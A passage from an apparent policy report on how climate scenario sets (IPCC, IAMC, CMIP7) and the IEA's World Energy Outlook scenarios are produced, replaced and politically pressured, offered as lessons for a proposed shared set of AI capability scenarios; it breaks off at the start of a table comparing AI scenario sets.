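| White House accord | The six companies comply, with no penalty for leaving | Congress makes the audits compulsory | The companies let it lapse |
| Company frameworks | The current texts stay in place | Developers promise to stop whatever their rivals do | Developers drop the remaining limits |
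| Pauses after incidents | Each company decides when to restart | An outside evaluator approves every restart | Companies carry on training |

The variants could lead to very different levels of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon of the best systems doubles after every four months of training, and that work stops completely during pauses. Pauses take up none of the year in the rolled-back variant, a quarter of it in the frozen one and half of it in the strengthened one. After four years, the time horizon has doubled 12 times in the rolled-back variant, 9 times in the frozen one and 6 times in the strengthened one, making it 4,096, 512 and 64 times its starting length.

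The real gaps would probably be smaller. Researchers can develop better methods while a training run is on hold, and rivals can keep training when one company stops. The White House accord has only American signatories, so it does not bind Chinese developers. Many safety measures aim to make AI less dangerous at a given level of ability, without necessarily slowing its progress. Comparing only time horizons would miss their main benefit.

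The frozen variant is the easiest to mistake for a forecast, but it is an unlikely one, because companies changed their rules several times within a few months in 2026. Comparing the variants can measure the effect of policy only if they all make the same assumptions about investment, algorithms and adoption, whereas the four RCPs differed in their background assumptions.

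## Who produces climate scenarios, and how a set is replaced

Researchers can compare variants of an AI baseline only if everyone who writes one uses the same background assumptions, and somebody has to organise that. In climate research, the IPCC organised it until April 2006, when its member governments decided to leave new scenarios to researchers. Several groups now share the work, and replacing a set takes them years.

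### The 2006 decision

The IPCC had already begun to step back from writing scenarios in November 2003, when it decided not to prepare new ones for its 2007 assessment. Instead, it would review published scenarios and criticism of the SRES set (IPCC, 2005). This left open who would write scenarios for the following assessment. In September 2005 the governments asked a task group to consider that question, and the group discussed its ideas with 85 experts from 36 countries in Seville in March 2006.

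The IPCC's chair then proposed a fairly active role for the organisation. In a note the IPCC (2006) circulated before its next session, he suggested a new task group to work out a joint process with researchers and consult bodies such as the World Bank and the International Energy Agency. The group would also plan a technical paper selecting a few emissions paths for climate modellers.

Governments debated the IPCC's role in scenarios in Mauritius from 26 to 28 April 2006. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), whose reporters follow United Nations environmental meetings, described the debate in *25th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-25)* (2006). The United States and Australia wanted the IPCC only to assess scenarios, while Germany, the Netherlands and others wanted it to coordinate their development as well. The American delegates argued that the IPCC's credibility as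 an assessor mattered most, and that it could not keep the two functions separate if it developed scenarios together with climate modellers. They had a point, because the IPCC had commissioned and approved the SRES scenarios and then assessed the research that used them.

Saudi Arabia thought the existing scenarios were sufficient and did not want to decide on future work while the 2007 assessment was unfinished. Many other delegates wanted a quick decision, because climate modellers and impact researchers need years of notice.

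The governments chose the narrower role for the IPCC. They agreed that the scientific community would develop the scenarios for a fifth assessment and that the IPCC "may catalyze such work". They also dropped the proposed task group in favour of a single meeting in 2007, as the United States had suggested. China, Peru and others doubted that experts from developing countries would be properly involved. The governments left that question to the meeting, but agreed to pay for 50 trips so that experts from developing and former communist countries could attend.

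### The plan that came out of the 2007 meeting

The meeting took place in September 2007 in Noordwijkerhout, in the Netherlands. Its steering committee chose the 130 or so participants from a much larger number of applicants, and more than 30 per cent came from developing or former communist countries. The IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions* (2008), the report of the meeting, contains a plan with five products:

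| Product | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Four RCPs | September 2008 |
| Climate model runs based on the RCPs | Autumn 2010 |
| New scenarios from IAM teams | Third quarter of 2010 |
| Global storylines | Third quarter of 2010 |
| Integrated scenarios, which match the new societies with the climate runs | Spring 2012 |

The main papers on the RCPs came out in 2011 and the finished SSPs in 2017, five years after the last product was due. The committee's chairs had warned that success was "by no means assured", and no institution existed to keep climate modellers, IAM teams and impact researchers in touch with one another.

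The choice of pathways depended on which modelling groups were available as well as on the published criteria. Seven groups had candidate scenarios, but not all confirmed they would take part. The committee picked the Austrian team for RCP8.5 partly because it could update A2, one of the SRES scenarios, which would let climate modellers compare new results with old ones. Impact researchers had also asked for strong warming in a vulnerable world, with fast population growth and low economic development. Some of RCP8.5's unusual assumptions were therefore included because its future users wanted them.

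The lowest pathway caused the most trouble. Policymakers at the meeting wanted one that fell to 2.6 watts per square metre by 2100, but only the Dutch team had published such a scenario with this type of model. The modellers thought it unwise to spend a great deal of computer time on a result that nobody had reproduced. The committee accepted the scenario on condition that it passed two tests:

1. The Dutch team had to review its assumptions and calculations, especially its treatment of bioenergy with carbon capture (burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground).
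2. The team then had to reproduce the scenario with the latest version of its model, and at least two other models had to reach a similar path. They could not rely on drastic changes of diet, an economic collapse or geo-engineering.

If the 2.6 scenario failed, the committee would use the Dutch team's 2.9 scenario, which other models had already matched. The 2.6 scenario passed and became RCP2.6.

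### Who does the work now

The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) ran those tests. IAM researchers founded it to coordinate scenario work after the 2006 Mauritius decision, and two of its three founders had written parts of the SRES report. Cointe's *Scenarios* describes how they persuaded the IPCC's chair that they could manage the process. For a few years, IPCC workshops and European research projects brought the researchers together almost every other month. The Mauritius decision changed who was responsible for the scenarios, but largely the same people kept making them.

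The work is now spread over five bodies:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| IPCC | Sets the dates of its assessments, holds workshops and assesses published scenarios |
| IAMC | Links the IAM teams, holds their annual conference and runs a wiki that documents their models |
| IIASA | Hosts the scenario databases and keeps the register of models |
| ICONICS, a committee of scenario researchers | Brings together people who develop and use the SSPs |
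| ScenarioMIP | Chooses the scenarios that climate models run |

The same people often serve in several of these roles. Detlef van Vuuren, for example, led the overview of the RCPs and the paper on the CMIP7 scenarios, and is on the team behind one of the seven markers.

Several governments support the World Climate Research Programme, which runs CMIP, but the IAMC has no comparable funding. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) explains how IAM teams fund their joint work instead. Most of this work takes place in model comparisons, in which several teams run the same scenarios following the same instructions.

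Until the 2000s, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University organised most of the comparisons. It invited teams it knew. The US government paid for some of them, and others could join if they found their own money. Since about 2010, the European Union has funded the main comparisons. A team normally has to belong to the consortium that won the grant, which can include partners from outside Europe. Teams outside the consortium may never be invited.

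Fujimori and colleagues list 23 major comparisons between 1993 and 2021. American organisers ran twelve, European organisers ten and a Japanese organiser one. The three most recent were all European. Who runs them matters for the IPCC because its mitigation volume relies heavily on comparisons. By one count, they supplied 937 of the 1,336 scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report.

### One cycle: the CMIP7 set

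By the time the IPCC finished its Sixth Assessment Report, the SSP scenarios were showing their age. They used historical data up to 2015, so several of the years they projected had already passed. Replacing them took these steps:

1. In 2023 researchers met in Reading, England, to plan the new set.
2. In January 2025 ScenarioMIP opened a draft paper to public comment. Outsiders could question the design, and modelling teams could see what data they would have to supply.
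3. In spring 2026 the first climate models began to run the scenarios.
4. In April 2026 the journal *Geoscientific Model Development* published the final paper.
5. On 1 September 2026 ScenarioMIP ended its embargo and released the emissions data to everyone.

The first results should appear later this year, and the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report is due in 2028 or 2029.

An embargo lets climate modellers start work before a release is ready for the public. But from April to September, outsiders could read about the design without being able to check the final emissions. President Trump posted about the retirement of RCP8.5 in the middle of that period, when the published figures for the new "High" scenario were still placeholders.

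The warming figures below come from the simple climate model that Hausfather used, and the full climate models may give different ones.

| Scenario | Emissions path | SSP | Marker model | Warming in 2100 (°C), with 5–95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible if governments roll back climate policy | SSP3 | GCAM (United States) | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | SSP5 | WITCH (Italy) | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
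| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2 | IMAGE (Netherlands) | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | SSP2 | COFFEE (Brazil) | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | SSP2 | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM (Austria) | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | About 1.5°C in 2100, with as little overshoot as plausible | SSP1 | REMIND-MAgPIE (Germany) | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
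| Low-to-negative | More overshoot, then net removal of greenhouse gases from the air | SSP2 | AIM (Japan) | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

"High-to-low" and "Medium" end the century with almost the same warming because their total emissions from 2024 to 2100 are similar, at 2,566 and 2,814 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. But by 2100 annual emissions are about zero in "High-to-low" and still 34 billion tonnes in "Medium", which passes 3°C of warming around 2110. This is one reason climate models will now run the scenarios to 2150 instead of 2100. A simplified extension continues to 2500 for slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets.

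### Starting from 2023

Modellers harmonised the new scenarios, as they had the earlier sets, by adjusting each model's emissions to match the historical record. For example, if the world emitted 41 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in a given year but one model puts the figure at 39, modellers add 2 billion tonnes to the model's figure for that year. They then shrink the addition over the following decades until the figures match the model's own projection. Without this adjustment, a climate model would respond as if emissions had suddenly fallen by 2 billion tonnes.

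The CMIP7 scenarios match observed emissions up to 2023, whereas the SSP set matched them up to 2015. IAM teams also had to stay close to observed trends until 2025, so the CMIP7 scenarios diverge only from 2026.

The scenarios in the older set separate too early. In the lowest, SSP1-1.9, emissions fall quickly from 2020, which did not happen, so plans that still use it are based on an outdated path. SSP1-1.9 has total emissions of about 110 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100. Its successor, "Very Low", has 310 billion tonnes, and the designers now think that warming will unavoidably exceed 1.5°C for a time.

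### Why no scenario leaves out climate policy

The SSP set started from baselines without new climate policy, and the CMIP7 set drops those baselines. "Medium" keeps the policies that countries had put into effect by 2025 and leaves out Paris Agreement pledges and net-zero targets that no law yet backs. "High" describes a rollback of current policy, and in the lower scenarios policy becomes stronger, sometimes after a delay. The three policy variants for an AI baseline in the previous section follow the same pattern.

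According to Hausfather, the designers stress that "Medium" "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario". They offer it as a benchmark for measuring the effects of stronger or weaker policy.

The change removes one cause of the confusion over RCP8.5, but a researcher who wants to know how much warming all climate policy to date has prevented now has to go back to older scenarios or build a new one.

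As with the RCPs, the gaps between the new scenarios do not isolate the effect of policy, because each marker comes from a different model. "High" is 0.4°C warmer than "Medium" in 2100, but the two also assume different societies. The 1.1°C gap between "Medium" and "Low" is a better guide to the effect of stronger policy, since both use SSP2. The policies assumed in "Medium" will be three or four years old when the next assessment appears.

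### How the IPCC screens everyone else's scenarios

The shared set mainly serves climate models. For its volume on cutting emissions, the IPCC also collects scenarios that modelling teams have produced for their own studies. For that volume of the Sixth Assessment Report, it assessed more than 2,000 global scenarios, which teams had submitted to a database at IIASA. It also accepted national and single-sector scenarios.

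In rough outline, the authors began the screening by checking the submissions, which took a lot of time. They then ran those with enough emissions data through simple climate models they had tuned to the findings of the physical science volume, and sorted the scenarios by how much warming each produced.

The last step depended on simple models that kept changing as physical scientists revised their estimates of radiative forcing and past warming, so the authors had to recalculate figures several times between drafts. They received the final models shortly before their deadline, and might not have received them in time if the pandemic had not delayed the volume.

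Modelling teams have since built quality checks into some of their comparisons. Fujimori and colleagues describe three:

- **The past.** The scenario has to agree with statistics on energy and farming.
- **The near future.** The scenario cannot change things faster than is feasible. A country cannot open twenty nuclear power plants in five years if it has plans for only two.
- **The sums.** The parts have to add up to the total, so that coal, oil, gas and other sources together equal the energy the scenario reports.

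These checks catch mistakes, but a scenario can pass all three and still make absurd assumptions about 2080. They also don't balance the mix of scenarios that teams submit. Most scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report used SSP2, the middle-of-the-road pathway, so readers saw many ways of changing the energy system but far fewer kinds of society.

After that assessment, several people who had worked on it recommended a permanent database, so that teams could submit and check scenarios before the IPCC's deadlines approached. This led to the Scenario Compass Initiative. The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* (2026) invites every modelling team to contribute, whether or not its work is relevant to the IPCC. Scenarios must come from a formal quantitative model and run to at least 2040, preferably to 2100.

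Teams had to submit their scenarios by 29 September 2026 to be considered for the first draft of the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report. The IPCC's authors can still consider later scenarios that meet the cut-off date for publications. Teams can submit unpublished scenarios and keep them private until a journal accepts the paper. The IPCC's authors decide which submitted scenarios to use.

The IAMC particularly encourages scenarios that depart from the middle of the road, address fairness, or explore a temporary overshoot of a temperature target. These could broaden the mix if teams have the money to produce them. The rule about formal models still excludes futures that exist only as stories, including many of the transformed societies that critics of the SSPs want to see.

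### What critics say about the system

One complaint is that too few models have too much influence. The four models that produced the RCPs (AIM, GCAM, IMAGE and MESSAGE) also produced markers for the 2026 set, in newer versions, and earlier versions of all four contributed to SRES in 2000. Of the seven new markers, only the one from Brazil's COFFEE model comes from outside Europe, the United States and Japan. Long experience is a good reason to choose a model, since few teams can meet the heavy data requirements, but relying on the same models means that the habits of a few groups have shaped the official range of futures for a quarter of a century.

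Carbon dioxide removal is the usual example. Cointe reports that critics attribute the models' preference for it to optimistic assumptions about new technology, the search for the cheapest path, and the discounting of future costs. Because large-scale removal appears in so many scenarios, it can look unavoidable even though nobody yet does it at that scale. The new set also includes it, with cumulative removal by 2150 reaching 655 billion tonnes in "Very Low" and 2,360 billion tonnes in "Low-to-negative".

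The same critics say that the models handle new technology better than changes in how people live, consider a narrow range of policies, and rarely explore economies that stop growing. Some conclude that IAMs are the wrong tool altogether. Cointe is more cautious and notes that modellers could change some of these features.

Such criticism is hard to settle because the models' assumptions are opaque. The models are so complicated that experts struggle to explain them to each other, and much of the IAMC's work is helping modelling groups understand one another's models. More teams now publish their code and documentation, which has brought both more trust and more criticism. The added criticism is an acceptable downside for models that influence policy.

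Scenario sets are replaced slowly, and the new cycle is not much faster. The main scenarios in the first volume of the Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, relied on observed data that ended in 2015, six years earlier. The observed data for CMIP7 end in 2023 and will be five or six years old when the next assessment is due.

Old scenarios also remain in use after their replacements appear. Most of the impact research in the IPCC's 2022 volume still relied on climate results from the RCPs or SRES. Regulations can keep an old scenario in use even longer than research does. If the imaginary river town wrote RCP8.5 into its building code in 2015, builders would have to follow it until the council amended the code, and ScenarioMIP has no way to tell the council that the set has changed.

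### The proposal for open model comparisons

In October 2025, Fujimori and colleagues proposed in *Nature Climate Change* that any team with an IAM be allowed to join the comparisons that feed the IPCC. Their proposal copies the way CMIP works. The fourteen co-authors include van Vuuren, Keywan Riahi and Jae Edmonds, who all helped create the present system.

Under their plan, a group with an idea for a comparison would send a short proposal to a central organisation, possibly the IAMC, which would decide whether to endorse it. The group would then publish the instructions for comment. Researchers from other fields could point out gaps, and a team whose model lacked, say, a detailed treatment of forests could ask for a change so that it could take part. Any team could then run the scenarios and submit the results to a common database, which would check them, automatically where possible.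 The organisers would publish their paper and release the data.

The scheme's designers expect several benefits. A team with a place in an international comparison may find it easier to raise money at home. More teams from developing countries could bring more attention to fairness, a subject on which richer countries still do most of the research. IAMs need much less computing power than climate models, so an open system could respond quickly to events, for instance by testing a new agreement from a climate summit.

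The IAMC recently posted instructions for national scenarios on its website and invited anyone to submit results. ScenarioMIP's recent work on the CMIP7 scenario set was also open.

Fujimori and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Coordination takes time, which could make the field as a whole less efficient. Models differ in ability and quality, and checking the results of inexperienced teams would add to the workload. Overly strict endorsement rules would delay research. The researchers do not think the field can switch suddenly, and they accept that some comparisons may need exemptions. Without additional money, they say, IAM teams may have to reconsider their priorities.

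The central organisation would also gain the power, now held by research funders, to decide which questions many teams work on together. If the same established teams ran it, new members could join the comparisons but have little say in what was studied. Fujimori and colleagues ask for inclusive endorsement and varied funding sources, but they do not specify who would choose the decision-makers.

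Established teams in countries such as China and Brazil would gain the most, because they already have models and mainly lack regular invitations and steady funding. An open invitation is of little use to a country without a model, which would first need years of training and support. Fujimori and colleagues expect that governments and charities will have to pay for this.

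## Political pressure on the International Energy Agency's scenarios

Unlike the IPCC, the International Energy Agency (IEA) still writes its own scenarios, using its own model. It publishes them every autumn in its *World Energy Outlook*. The governments whose policies the scenarios describe pay for the work. Both opponents of fossil fuels and governments that support fossil fuels have tried to change the scenarios.

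### The agency and its yearly Outlook

The IEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. It grew out of the energy crisis of 1973–74 and has more than 30 member countries, according to Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock*. Members keep emergency stocks of oil, and in March 2026 the agency coordinated the release of 400 million barrels. China and India are associates, not members.

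The United States is a major funder of the agency, providing 14 per cent of its budget according to *IEA*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief (Evans and Nam, 2025).

The IEA's own abstract for *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) calls the Outlook "the most authoritative source" of global energy analysis and projections. Evans and Nam also rank it among the most influential yearly publications on energy and emissions. It covers every major fuel and region, and it comes out far more often than the shared climate scenarios. A company deciding whether to open an oil field that will produce for thirty years needs an estimate of demand in 2050, and a figure from a government-backed agency is easier to defend to a bank than the company's own guess.

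### What counts as a policy

Most of the IEA's scenarios differ in which government plans they include. Suppose a country's law requires 20 per cent of new cars to be electric, a published government bill would raise this to 50 per cent by 2035, and the president has promised 100 per cent by 2040. A scenario based on existing law uses 20 per cent. A scenario that includes formal proposals uses up to 50 per cent, depending on whether the modellers expect the bill to pass and enough chargers to be built. A scenario that includes every pledge uses 100 per cent. If the modellers start from a temperature target instead, they calculate how many electric cars the target requires, whatever the government has promised.

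| Scenario | Editions | What it counts as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference Scenario | Until 2009 | Measures that governments had already adopted |
| Current Policies (CPS) | 2010 to 2019, and again from 2025 | Policies and regulations already in place |
| New Policies | 2010 to 2018 | Existing policies plus announced measures and targets, which the agency assessed cautiously |
| Stated Policies (STEPS) | From 2019 | Existing policies, formal proposals and official strategies, where the agency thinks governments are likely to carry them out |
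| Sustainable Development | From 2017, since discontinued | Whatever would meet the United Nations' energy goals and the Paris Agreement |
| Announced Pledges (APS) | From 2021, but not in the 2025 report | Every national energy and climate pledge, met in full and on time |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 (NZE) | Outlined in 2020, a full scenario from 2021 | Whatever would bring energy emissions to net zero by 2050 |

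In 2010 the IEA renamed the Reference Scenario "Current Policies" and introduced New Policies as its central scenario. In 2019 it renamed New Policies "Stated Policies" but kept much the same approach. The name "New Policies" could suggest that the modellers had invented policies of their own. The IEA has described Stated Policies as "a mirror to the plans of today's policymakers", which makes governments responsible for the result.

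The Stated Policies Scenario reflects government targets selectively. The agency says it checks whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow a government to meet its target, and that it does not assume countries achieve aspirational goals such as those in the Paris Agreement. The scenario therefore depends on the agency's judgement much more than the Current Policies Scenario does.

### The campaign for a 1.5°C scenario

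Center for Jobs' *Gloomy Prospects in IEA's Latest World Energy Outlook* describes an edition from the years when New Policies was the central scenario. In that scenario, energy demand grew by more than a quarter by 2040 and oil demand also rose, even with the measures and targets governments had announced.

Campaign groups such as Oil Change International, joined by some investors and scientists, objected that a central scenario with these results favoured fossil fuels. They argued that companies planning for growing demand would build oil fields and pipelines that a 1.5°C world could not use, and would have a financial interest in keeping them open. The Sustainable Development scenario did not satisfy the campaigners, who wanted one that limited warming to 1.5°C and featured prominently in the report.

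The agency outlined a net-zero pathway in 2020 and made it a full scenario in 2021, with the lowest fossil fuel use in the set. The 2020 edition also dropped Current Policies, which had the highest fossil fuel use, because the agency found it "difficult to imagine" such a pathway prevailing in the circumstances of the time.

### American pressure

Stated Policies stayed in the set, and its results for fossil fuels changed considerably from one edition to the next.

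| Edition | Fossil fuel demand under Stated Policies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Coal is in structural decline, but it is too early to declare a peak in oil or gas |
| 2021 | Fossil fuel use levels off from the late 2020s and falls only slightly by 2050 |
| 2022 | Coal peaks within a few years, gas by the end of the decade and oil in the mid-2030s |
| 2024 | Coal, oil and gas all peak before 2030 |
| 2025 | Coal is at or near its peak, oil peaks around 2030 and gas by 2035 |

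The Trump administration called the finding that demand would soon peak nonsensical and threatened to leave the agency. Evans and Nam cite a July 2025 Politico report on a growing American pressure campaign. According to that report, some Republicans said the agency had discouraged investment in fossil fuels by publishing scenarios with early peaks in demand, whereas the climate campaigners had complained that it encouraged such investment. Both groups assumed that companies use the central scenario to guide their investments.

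The same administration had attacked RCP8.5 for assuming too much coal. The two complaints are compatible, because warming would stay far below the level in RCP8.5 even if oil and gas kept growing.

In November 2025 the agency brought back its Current Policies scenario after five editions without it. Evans and Nam, who criticise the decision, attribute it to American pressure. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group critical of the agency, welcomed the return of a scenario that does not assume countries will meet the Paris Agreement's goals.

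The agency gives a different explanation. In *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, a summary of the 2025 edition, the IEA writes that "there is no single storyline about the future of energy" and that none of its scenarios is a forecast. It also describes less momentum behind efforts to cut emissions. Since the agency dropped the scenario in 2020, the United States had begun leaving the Paris Agreement and cutting support for clean energy, and oil, gas and coal use had all reached records in 2024. These were reasonable grounds for including a higher scenario, even without a threat. Both explanations could be true, and the timing still suggests that the pressure mattered.

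### One edition, two definitions

The 2025 edition shows how much depends on which policies a scenario includes. Both of the scenarios below start from the same energy system.

| Result in the 2025 edition | Current Policies | Stated Policies |
|---|---|---|
| World energy demand by 2035 | Up 15% | Up 8% |
| Oil demand | Still rising in 2050, at 113 million barrels a day | Levels off around 2030 at 102 million barrels a day, then slowly declines |
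| Gas demand | Up 31% by 2050 | Rises until about 2035 |
| Coal demand | A fifth lower by 2050 | At or near its peak, then in steady decline |
| Electric share of new car sales | Levels off at about 40% after 2035 | Above 50% by 2035 |
| Renewables become the largest energy source | Before 2050 | Early 2040s |
| Warming in 2100 | 2.9°C | 2.5°C |

Companies plan to add 300 billion cubic metres a year of liquefied natural gas (LNG) export capacity by 2030. In the Current Policies scenario, buyers take all of it and prices stay higher than in the Stated Policies scenario, where 65 billion cubic metres of LNG supply would have no buyer in 2030. A company that took Current Policies as a forecast might approve another plant, while one that relied on Stated Policies would probably wait.

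The two scenarios also differ in how quickly new technologies spread. The agency takes "a cautious perspective" on this in Current Policies and assumes lower barriers in Stated Policies. Under Current Policies, for example, annual additions of solar power stay at about today's 540 gigawatts until 2035, and electric cars never gain a larger share of sales in India or the United States. The 0.4°C difference in warming therefore reflects both additional policies and a more optimistic view of technology. Running Current Policies with the technology assumptions of Stated Policies would help separate these two effects.

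Freezing the law also has odd effects where governments usually renew or tighten it. Evans and Nam list policies that the 2025 version of Current Policies leaves out:

- Japan and South Korea do not carry out their latest electricity plans.
- EU countries miss their pledges to phase out coal.
- Brazil, Turkey and India do not start their planned emissions trading schemes.
- The EU, China, India and others stop extending or tightening efficiency rules for buildings, appliances and vehicles.

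A government that has raised its fuel-economy standard every few years for decades would have to stop doing so to match the scenario. A scenario can also err in the opposite direction, because governments do drop plans. Under Stated Policies, US renewable capacity in 2035 is 30 per cent lower in the 2025 edition than in the previous one, mostly because a new government changed its policies.

### Critics and defenders of the revived scenario

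The strongest defence of the Current Policies scenario is that it limits what the agency has to guess. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, a report from the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank, calls the scenario "a more realistic baseline" and urges the agency to go further. The report argues that earlier scenarios rested on aspirations and promises that had become disconnected from events, and that relying on them could lead governments and investors to waste money.

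A useful baseline is not necessarily the most likely future. Renewables set a record for new installations in 2024 for the 23rd year in a row, but in the Current Policies scenario, solar power, the fastest-growing renewable, stops setting records almost immediately. The Institute for Energy Research also supports the scenario's figure of 113 million barrels of oil a day because it is closer to other forecasters' numbers. That is weak evidence unless those forecasters worked independently and have been accurate in the past.

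The institute blames the agency's forecast that oil demand would peak before 2030 on the Announced Pledges scenario, which assumes that governments keep every promise. But by 2024 the Stated Policies scenario, which does not assume that countries will meet their aspirational targets, also projected that peak. Critics can still argue that the agency trusted government plans too much, and its revisions give them some support. The 2025 edition projected about 6 per cent more coal use and 7 per cent more gas use in 2030 than the previous year's edition had. These moderate revisions did not remove the peak.

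Ember, a climate think tank, thinks Stated Policies instead underestimates clean energy. In Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025), Ember says the scenario should be a floor for clean energy, not a ceiling, because it leaves out exponential growth in new technologies and other announced commitments.

American critics of the agency have called Current Policies "business as usual" and the likely scenario. In an article before the 2025 edition, the agency warned that this label can mislead, because new technologies are already spreading quickly and business as usual in those areas would mean that they continue to spread. Evans and Nam go further and describe the scenario as a world in which governments "abandon" their plans. This wording is also loaded, because modellers who leave a bill out of a scenario are not predicting that its sponsors will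 withdraw it, although the effect on energy demand is the same.

### The 2026 edition

The agency published the next edition on 19 November 2026, after the war in Iran had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The scenario names did not change, and the edition keeps Net Zero. It has separate chapters for the IEA's *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026) and *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026).

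Projected warming in 2100 also stayed the same as in 2025, at about 2.9°C under Current Policies and 2.5°C under Stated Policies, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), an article in an Indian environmental magazine. Current Policies now includes only policies that governments had implemented by August 2026, so the same name covers a different list of laws each year. According to Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite*, the corresponding carbon dioxide emissions stay at about 38 billion tonnes a year until 2050 if rules do not change, and fall to 30 billion tonnes under announced policies.

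By 2035, electricity supplies nearly the same share of the energy that consumers use under Current Policies (28 per cent) and Stated Policies (29 per cent). Under Net Zero it supplies 35 per cent, and the world needs no new conventional oil and gas projects with long lead times.

The main addition is the Additional Response Case, in which governments react more strongly to the energy crisis. Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) reports that oil demand in this case is 97 million barrels a day in 2035, 4.4 million lower than under Stated Policies. It falls to 85 million by 2050. In energy-importing regions, electric vehicle sales in 2035 are about 10 per cent higher than under Stated Policies, and heat pump sales are 50 per cent higher. The agency used Stated Policies as the baseline for this comparison, even though it had brought back Current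 Policies a year earlier.

The Institute for Energy Research's *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense* (2026) reports that both scenarios make the same assumption about the war, that ships can pass freely through the strait by the end of 2027. If the strait stays restricted for longer, both will be wrong in the same way, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

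The institute welcomed the edition's emphasis on energy security. It noted that the press release did not mention Net Zero, but acknowledged that the report and its executive summary do. Blackmon's opinion post *The Real News In IEA's 2026 Global Outlook* (2026) treats that omission as the main news and counts one use of "climate change" in the executive summary. A scenario can therefore remain in a report of more than 560 pages and still disappear from much of the public discussion.

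### How order, names and inclusion shape the reading

The agency does not attach probabilities to its scenarios. Readers who need a single number for 2050 therefore look for signs of which one it considers most likely, such as which comes first or which name sounds most neutral. In the 2025 edition, Current Policies came first in both the detailed chapters and the data tables. Evans and Nam counted each scenario's mentions per 100 pages and found that Stated Policies appeared slightly more often than Current Policies, while mentions of Net Zero had continued to fall.

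"Current Policies" also sounds like a description of the present, while "Stated Policies" can sound like a list of politicians' promises. Someone who knew only the names would probably choose Current Policies as the neutral option, without knowing that solar installations stop growing in that scenario.

News coverage often leaves out the scenario's name. The headline of Gas Outlook's *Coal and oil to peak by 2030* presents a result from Stated Policies as the finding of the whole report. New Energy World, an energy trade magazine, contrasts the growth of oil and gas under Current Policies with "previous IEA forecasts". The agency had restored a scenario with narrower rules rather than raised a forecast, and under Stated Policies oil demand still levelled off around 2030.

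In another example, Daily Sabah reports an agency forecast that oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz could fall from 20 million barrels a day before the war to under 2 million by 2035. Blackmon traces the figure to a separate "Low Hormuz Case", which explores one possible response to the crisis.

Readers also treat scenarios that start from a goal as recommendations. The Institute for Energy Research writes that the agency spent years telling the world to stop investing in new oil and gas. The 2026 version of Net Zero needs no new long-lead-time projects because it assumes that demand falls quickly. Down To Earth reported in a headline that the Outlook backed a pledge, promoted by the hosts of the 2026 United Nations climate conference, to raise electricity's share of energy use to 35 per cent by 2035. Net Zero reaches that share because its modellers had to meet a climate target.

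Some readers keep the distinction between scenarios and forecasts. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* introduces the IEA's set as "scenarios, not predictions or forecasts". The shareholder advocacy group ACCR writes in its investor bulletin *IEA 2025 World Energy Outlook* (2025) that whether a high-risk future happens is increasingly a matter of choice.

The order of the scenarios does not alone determine how people read them. Current Policies came first in 2025, yet Gas Outlook and Carbon Brief both led with the peak in Stated Policies. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, has long denied that a peak is near and claimed that Current Policies proved it right. People tend to choose the scenario that suits them, but they can choose only from those in the report.

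Whether the World Energy Outlook includes a scenario matters more than the order in which it presents them. From 2020 to 2024, it had no Current Policies scenario for an oil exporter to cite. The 2025 edition restored that scenario, so anyone can now attribute its projected oil demand of 113 million barrels a day in 2050 to the IEA and leave out the warning that it is not a forecast. The same edition dropped the Announced Pledges scenario, which left campaigners without a new figure for what governments had promised. The agency said it would publish that scenario once more countries had submitted their climate plans.

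Political pressure therefore shifts from the results to the choice and presentation of scenarios. A government would cause a scandal if it ordered modellers to change the oil figure for 2050. It can more easily ask the agency to add a scenario, rename one or move one to an earlier chapter, because the agency can defend each of these changes as a matter of presentation. A government that pays 14 per cent of the agency's budget can use that funding to press such a request, and the sponsor of a shared set of AI scenarios could do the same.

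## Proposals for a shared reference set of AI scenarios

AI researchers have no shared set of scenarios that a sponsor could try to influence. Governments, think tanks and companies have published several sets that others could use, and some of the writers already criticise each other's drafts. But nobody appears to maintain AI scenarios the way climate researchers maintain theirs, with many outside teams running the same scenarios and a group deciding when to replace them.

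### Five sets that others could use

Five sets are detailed enough for other researchers to build on. Four come from the OECD, the UK Government Office for Science, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and the Anthropic Institute. The fifth comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe three levels of ability that AI could reach by 2030:

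- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents.

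An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do it today.

| Set | Horizon | Axes | Numbers | Probabilities | Sponsor | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
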